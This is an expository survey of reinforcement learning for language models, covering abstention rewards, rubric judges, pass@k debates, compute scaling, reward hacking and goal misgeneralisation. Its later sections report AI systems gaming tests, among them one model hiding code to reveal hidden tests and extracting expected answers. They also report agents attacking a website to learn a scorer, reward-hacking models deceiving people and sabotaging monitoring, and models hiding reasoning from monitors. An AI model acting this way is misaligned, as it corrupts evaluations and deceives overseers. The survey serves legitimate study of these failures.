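If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses c points and no answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The designer's choice of c therefore determines how confident the model has to be before it answers.

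With GRPO, penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to abstain only if some of its sampled answers already abstain. GRPO subtracts the mean score and rescales, so if a model guesses eight times and is right twice, the advantages are +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones, whether errors score 0 or −1. If one of the six wrong answers had instead been "I don't know", which scores 0, its advantage would be −0.58 without the penalty and +0.44 with it. A model that never abstains may first need examples of abstaining.

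Rewarding abstention directly has its own risk, because it is hard to check whether a model really doesn't know. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for such unchecked claims. In one test, a model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. It could answer "buggy" and give an input, which earned a reward of r if the function failed on that input. Or it could answer "correct", which earned a reward of b without any check, so the model could bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still receive b.

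Suppose a model's inputs work with probability p, and it earns r for an input that works and b for a bluff. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest when pr is greater than b. One code model started with p = 0.735, so with r = 1, bluffing earns more if b is above 0.735. The same rule applies to abstention, where "I don't know" earns b and a right answer earns r. With r = 1, a model that solves 70% of the problems it attempts earns more by abstaining on all of them if b is above 0.7.

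Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest response at most 20% of the time. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. When the ratio was just below 1, the result depended on whether the model could improve quickly enough. In one set of puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's attempts got better and p rose. In four control runs, honest attempts earned r at random, with the probability fixed at its starting value, and all four collapsed because improving didn't increase the reward. The average reward at the start of training therefore isn't enough to predict what a model will learn.

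A larger reward for honest attempts isn't always better. With pr/b at 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because their habit of answering "buggy" had spread to those programs. A more promising approach was to train at a high ratio first and lower it once p had risen. On harder puzzles with a final ratio of 0.92, this kept the model at least 67% honest, whereas models trained at 0.92 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and never recovered above 47%.

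The models were small, with at most about 4 billion weights, and the researchers built the flaw into the reward on purpose. But real tests miss bugs too, so a model rewarded for passing them can also earn reward for incorrect code.

### Rubrics and human examples

A check can also be accurate and still miss much of what people want. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs, rewarding it for passing unit tests. The model learned to rewrite whole functions, despite instructions not to. The researchers then trained a second network to distinguish the model's fixes from human ones, and multiplied the test score by that network's estimated probability that a person wrote the fix. A fix that passed the tests with an estimate of 0.7 earned 0.7, and one that failed earned 0 regardless of the estimate. With this combined reward, accuracy rose from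 50% to 65%, about as much as with tests alone, while the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

A story or a piece of medical advice may have no test to run or correct answer to look up. Developers can instead have a language model score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, but a policy can exploit this judge just as it can exploit a reward model. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction using a fixed rubric. Its training score kept rising, but the quality of its stories, as judged by a stronger model, stopped improving within a few hundred updates.

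Their remedy was to change the target during training. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 updates, the team adds a criterion, which gets half of the total weight while the older ones share the rest equally. The model kept improving past 1,000 updates. On one fiction test, it beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained with a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This shows that the gains weren't only a quirk of AI judges, but the human test didn't include a model trained with a fixed rubric.

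Rubrics also help with uniform groups, because they can rank eight failed attempts by how close each came to success. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite questions for a search tool. They based a rubric on expert judgements of about 100 rewrites and combined it with a score for the documents found. Scores differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a reward that recorded only success or failure, and search results improved by up to 6%. The team wanted to train agents for fields such as finance, where no automatic check exists, but tested the method on general-knowledge questions with known answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for detailed scores than for rubrics where no check is possible.

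### Tasks with tools

When a model uses tools, the environment appends the model's tokens and also runs its commands or searches, returning results that the model couldn't fully predict. A single attempt may include many of these exchanges, and the check often comes only at the end, for example when the finished program runs.

R1 could not use search engines or calculators. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each check took long enough to slow training, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's earlier model.

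*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's report on its M2 models, describes training with CISPO on multi-step tasks. Each training example consists of the text the model had in front of it and the action it took. The software around the model may shorten or rewrite the record of earlier steps during a long task, and splitting the attempt this way means the model doesn't have to learn how the software does so. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents on several kinds of task in sequence, uses GSPO throughout because errors in the ratios for individual tokens can add up over long attempts.

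Zhao and colleagues conclude from laboratories' reports that further training of the base model has become a central source of differences in ability between leading systems. The contribution of checked answers is less clear. A published formula like MiniMax's doesn't show how much of a model's skill comes from training on such answers. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT gives neither the weight of the reward for correctness nor the share of computing power used for training with that reward.

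## What checked-answer training adds to a language model

Training on checked answers made R1-Zero much better at competition mathematics. It may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only made it more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. If such training only improves reliability, the gains should stop once the model nearly always solves every problem the base model could solve at all.

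### Giving a model many attempts

To separate the two explanations, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves with at least one of k sampled answers. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts.

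Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.05. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better with only one attempt. But it can no longer solve the second problem at all, so the base model overtakes it once each model gets five attempts.

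To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5. When k equals n, a single correct answer is enough to count the problem as solved. The score at the highest k on a curve can therefore depend on a few lucky samples, especially on a test as short as AIME, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

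### The case that training only improves reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on checked answers. For mathematics, they used five base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, and versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They gave the models six mathematics tests, ranging from school word problems to AIME, and also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures.

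The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME eventually fell behind.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models did not. With many attempts at the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one trained model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more. In a group of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

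A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems (success rate below 5%). On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base models' results, although the AIME check covered very few problems.

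The team also trained a 7-billion-weight model itself, using six methods, on 2,000 competition problems. These are the GRPO run's results on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

As training continued, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 256 attempts. At 150 updates this loss is small, and the claim that base models consistently do better at 256 attempts is too strong. Three of the other five methods slightly beat the base model's 69.1%, and on an easier test all six beat the base model by up to about a point. The evidence for little or no gain at 256 attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general loss. Reliability also had plenty of room to improve, since no method solved more than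 28.1% of problems on the first attempt at this stage.

One likely cause is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail, as most groups do on the hardest problems. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and may make correct answers to the hardest problems even rarer. Yue and colleagues also point out that a program learning Go can start from random play, but a language model has so many possible answers that it has to start from what it learned from text. Answers unlike that text are usually nonsense and score 0, so training keeps the model close to what it already writes.

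A loss of variety explains only part of the result. When the team made the trained model's sampling as varied as the base model's, the trained model scored slightly better when given many attempts, but still below the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 also helped a little. A small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, even though it is meant to keep the model close to the original.

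Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning cannot. The comparison shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one what it didn't find by itself, but not how the reasoning first arose. R1 was a much larger model and had itself improved through reinforcement learning.

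### Gains that remain after many attempts

Other studies have found improvements even when models get many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem. BoxNet is a reasoning task on which the base model seldom succeeds.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
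|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1024 changed by only two problems on each of the two AIME tests, up on one and down on the other, so these changes are weak evidence. The gain on BoxNet is much larger. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training raised the BoxNet score to 67.0% but lowered pass@1024 on CodeContests to 60.5%. Google's Gemma model, trained on the same mathematics, did worse on BoxNet with one attempt but improved from 16% to 30% with 1,024.

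Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar new problems. In a simplified mathematical version, the strategies with the most support from training keep their original proportions relative to one another, and the rest disappear.

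Suppose the base model uses algebra 60% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and geometry 10%, and training rewards algebra and geometry equally but doesn't reward search. Algebra rises to 86%, geometry rises to 14% and search falls to zero. The model is then more likely to solve a new problem that requires geometry, but it can no longer solve one that requires search. The same training can therefore raise pass@k on one test and lower it on another without creating a new strategy.

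Pass@k at a large k depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/k. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, pass@1024 for that problem rises from 10% to 64%, while pass@1 hardly changes. The gain on BoxNet could therefore come from making rare solutions more likely. Any solution has some probability under the base model, and Yue and colleagues concede that even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct one. A claim that an ability is new is therefore testable only if it specifies how many attempts the base model gets.

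### What sixteen answers can reveal

Cheng and colleagues also examined the strategies directly. They sampled 16 answers per question from the Qwen model before and after training, using 240 questions from six tests of mathematics, science and programming. BoxNet was not one of the tests. They then used a language model to describe the strategy in each answer and group answers that used the same one.

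After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base-model answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check.

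Sixteen answers are enough to detect a large shift like this one, but too few to show that the base model never uses a given strategy.

| How often the base model uses a strategy | Chance that 16 answers all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 20% | 3% |

A second batch of answers from the base model would also contain strategies missing from the first. If the base model used one strategy 80% of the time and four others 5% each, about 9% of the answers in the second batch would count as new. Without a comparison to a figure like that, the 12.7% is weak evidence about the effect of training. Strategies also counted whether or not they produced a correct answer, so some of the new ones may have been useless.

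### Longer training and help from a teacher

Longer training might help a model find solutions that it misses at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL's developers reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. More training had the opposite effect in Yue and colleagues' runs, but those lasted only 450 updates and used only mathematics. ProRL also took steps to keep the answers varied and periodically reset the policy. Cheng and colleagues add that large gains usually appear on tests where the base model solves few problems even with many attempts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

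Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackled the groups in which every answer fails. Their training has three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Train the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256.
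3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard for the model but still produces some successes.

Training with a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, across five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary training on checked answers lowered it by 0.5 points. This method can't show whether reinforcement learning alone creates abilities, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found. But the results suggest that a model may need only a few examples before it can learn the rest from its own attempts.

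Imitation on a larger scale can do more damage to a model's other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen model to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions by a larger model. It scored 63% on AIME 2024, nearly twice as much as the copy trained by reinforcement learning. But it got much worse at programming, and its score for following instructions fell from 66% to 22%. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 60% for following instructions.

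### Partial credit

A more detailed reward can help a model where a simple check of the final answer fails. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only exact matches. The table shows how often four models produced it before and after training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
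| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A model's starting probability of producing the quotation mattered more than its size. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and learned nothing. The team then gave Qwen3-1.7B a dense reward, which was higher when fewer single-character changes were needed to turn its answer into the quotation, and the model reached nearly 50%.

They repeated the comparison on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers (x, y) from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. Before training, a 7-billion-weight model got this right 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised its success rate to 10.2%. Training in which another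 language model also gave partial credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%.

A model with a 3.9% chance per attempt would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so by that measure the base model could already solve it. Clay and colleagues nevertheless present the result as evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. In a harder test, they first trained the model away from the correct answer until the answer appeared in none of 128 samples. The model then learned some of the steps from partial credit, but it still never reached the answer.

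The experiment shows that a lack of useful feedback can hold back a model that is able to learn. But someone had to know the solution to give partial credit, much as Cai and colleagues' method needed a teacher. The model was also trained and tested on the same problem, so the result doesn't show that it became better at others. A detailed reward also has to be correct, as do hints in other reinforcement learning tasks. In the quotation task, a model that had already practised the quotation did worse with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as exact matches.

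### Why random rewards can seem to work

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Clay and colleagues argue that this result depends on the model and on the range of training prompts, so it may not mean that rewards hardly matter in general.

| Model | Training prompts | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 mathematics problems | better at mathematics |
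| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 varied conversations | little change on one mathematics test, worse on another |
| OLMo 3 | 100 mathematics problems | school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, other skills mostly intact |
| OLMo 3 | 10,000 mixed prompts | scores on all tests collapsed |

One explanation for the effect of random rewards is that a model gives its most probable answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers most often too. When the same few problems come up repeatedly, those answers become even more probable. This helps if they are usually correct, as they are for a Qwen model with strong mathematical training, and does harm otherwise. With a wide range of prompts, random rewards reinforce many different answers, and the model's probabilities spread out over more answers, whatever the problem.

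This explanation fits the four results but is incomplete. Common answers also get low random scores more often, and the policy gradient's average update is zero when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Something else must make the changes add up in one direction. Clipping may be the cause, because it limits increases in the probability of rare tokens more than common ones.

The results show that experiments on a single family of models can mislead. If random rewards also improve a model's score, the designers of a new reward can credit it with the gain only if it does better than random rewards.

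### How gains grow with computing power

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computing power used for the original training on text. They also cite OpenAI's statement that it used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its earlier model, o1. Runs of this size are too expensive to repeat, so developers want to predict the result from a shorter run.

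Khatri and colleagues fit the average success rate R after an amount of computing power C with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the success rate before training, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A simpler alternative is a log-linear curve, which rises by the same amount with every doubling of computing power.

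In this example, the success rate starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The log-linear curve matches the B = 1 curve at 5,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, B = 1 | Sigmoid, B = 2 | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 40,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
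| 320,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The first and last curves are almost indistinguishable up to 20,000 GPU-hours, but extrapolating them to a much longer run gives very different predictions.

In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the sigmoid to the first half of the run, leaving out the earliest part, and the curve closely predicted the second half. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and three repeated smaller runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to results from training on text, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data.

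The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one comparison with the same starting model, calculating the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches slowed the early gains but also raised the ceiling. So a run that levels off hasn't necessarily reached the limit of what the base model can learn. Many other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model improved.

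These predictions covered new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested both curves on other subjects. They fitted the curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, which took nearly twice the computing power. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. The log-linear curve was more accurate for the model trained only on mathematics, and the sigmoid was more accurate for the one trained on mathematics and programming.

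It may also be hard to estimate the ceiling from a short run. For the model trained on both subjects, the fitted ceiling on one programming test was 48.5% when the team measured training in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in updates. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100%, with half of the gain coming only after more than a million GPU-hours. The evidence therefore supports forecasts up to about twice the computing power already used, on problems like those in training.

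## Checking whether a trained agent pursues the intended goal

A success rate measures how well an agent scores in a test, but not which goal it is pursuing. An agent with a high success rate can still be reward hacking, which means scoring well without producing the intended result. It can also be prone to goal misgeneralisation, which means producing the intended result in training but competently pursuing something else when conditions change.

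The designer's reward helps to distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a flawed reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the designer's reward in new conditions, even if that reward was perfect. The paper also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a simple loss of ability.

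| Failure | Where it appears | Score there | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | wherever the score is flawed, including training | high | capable, but not what the designer intended |
| Goal misgeneralisation | new conditions | low | capable, but directed at the wrong goal |
| Loss of ability | new conditions | low | nothing sensible |

The remedies also differ, because reward hacking calls for a better score, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal may need more varied training with the same score.

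### High scores without the intended result

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The developers wanted the agent to finish races quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

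Measuring the share of races finished would have revealed the problem immediately, whereas someone looking only at the score would think the agent was an excellent racer. The agent's loop resembles the circles of the simulated bicycle, but here nobody had added a faulty hint. The score came with the game, and the developers assumed that it matched their goal. OpenAI suggested adding human demonstrations, occasional human feedback or experience from similar games, which all provide information about the goal that the score lacks.

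Language models can also find ways to score well without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

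| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator drops the four tasks. An evaluator who reports 30% assumes that the model could not have solved any of the four honestly, and one who reports 70% assumes that it could have solved them all. An evaluator who reports 50% assumes that the four tasks are typical, which is doubtful if models cheat most when they are stuck.

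METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, but METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Asking a model not to cheat may not be enough to stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. It reproduces a test that METR published in 2025, in which the model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat" and fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. These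 differences could be due to chance if the samples were small, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the hacking.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. The comparisons used different tasks and definitions of cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their test's scorer worked.

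### What models learn from tasks they can cheat on

If cheating succeeds during training, the update makes it more likely, as it does any action with a positive advantage. Controlled studies suggest that a model can also learn to misbehave in other ways. Rogero reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a check limited to casual conversations would have missed it.

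Another treatment, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This may work because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so training doesn't also reinforce disobedience. Rogero says that the reason is still poorly understood and that the technique has gaps. Inoculation prompting also doesn't fix the flawed score, so developers still have to repair the tests.

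Developers can look for cheating in the model's written reasoning. In one 2026 benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of the hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such statements would have missed the other 28%. If developers penalize the cheating that the monitor finds during training, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and continue to cheat.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's reasoning, and its monitoring had caught relevant incidents. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating is good news only if there is separate evidence that detection still works. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says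 the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

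The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had always earned the same amount, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal the designers meant.

The number of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure of whether it is trying to get them, because many coins lie on its way to the right. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain this small difference.

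Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Suppose each coin is worth 10 and an agent that always goes right misses half of the randomly placed ones. It loses an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 per level, or 1% of the reward. That is a weak incentive to learn the right goal, but without any random coins there is none. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was also enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

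A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. This makes it hard to know in advance how much variety is enough.

Sometimes even a human observer can't tell from the training which goal was intended. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned to rely on colour more than shape, but whether this was wrong depends on what the designer intended.

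An agent can also keep pursuing a step that is no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

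Different parts of one agent may learn different goals. In CoinRun, a PPO agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times that it got there.

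### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a general reason to expect such gaps. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action but doesn't necessarily make the agent want reward. The mathematics of policy gradients supports him, because the return is only a multiplier in the update and the agent never has to observe it or have a concept of it. Similarly, when MENACE's operator added beads after a win, the machine became more likely to repeat its winning moves without having any desire for beads.

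The argument shows that an agent trained to maximise reward isn't necessarily trying to get reward. Levine agrees that we often can't infer this goal from the training, especially when the agent's new environment differs from the one it was trained in. Some trained agents may still seek reward.

Turner's point is less persuasive for agents that plan, such as MuZero, than for a plain policy network, because MuZero's predicted reward is part of what it optimises when it chooses a move. But these predictions may be wrong in new conditions, as the CoinRun critic's values were.

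Broad training may favour reward-seeking. A habit such as going right fails in some environments, but working out what the grader checks and doing that succeeds in nearly all of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect models to discover this strategy more often as developers scale up reinforcement learning. More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent's habit of going right, but it may not remove reward-seeking. An agent that correctly predicts what the grader checks, and does it, earns as much as one that pursues the intended goal, so the reward can't distinguish them.

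Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models behave this way by changing what the models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They did not put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test and choose what it thought the evaluators wanted to see.

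In one test, models could complete their task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
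| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure rests on about 300 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. On 14 coding tests, the effect of beliefs about the grader tended to grow during training, while the effect of beliefs about users or company leaders changed little when no grader was involved. The late model therefore wasn't just more easily influenced by documents in general. The behaviour of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version that people outside the study had trained to hack rewards.

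These results are strong evidence that beliefs about scoring can come to guide what a model does. They are consistent with Turner, who denied only that reward automatically becomes the goal, and the early model responded much less. The test can't distinguish whether the late model values reward for its own sake or seeks approval as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model may think about graders during a coding task but not in ordinary conversation.

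### How well a goal explains behaviour

An evaluator can check whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour at all before checking whether it is the right goal. Langosco and colleagues did this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the policy is an agent that usually takes the best step toward some square, and the second is that it is a device that reacts only to the kind of square in front of it. The better explanation is the hypothesis under which the observed path is more probable.

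| Policy | −log probability if an agent | −log probability if a device | Chance that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 7% |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions. The method distinguishes a wrong goal from a loss of ability, but it gives the same result, 99.99%, for the right and wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

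In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure, based on how well a posited utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that better actions are more probable and chooses the degree of randomness that fits best. The score is the average of

log(predicted probability of the action taken / probability under random choice).

Suppose the agent has four possible moves, and only one leads toward the supposed goal.

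| How often the agent makes that move | Score |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.39 |

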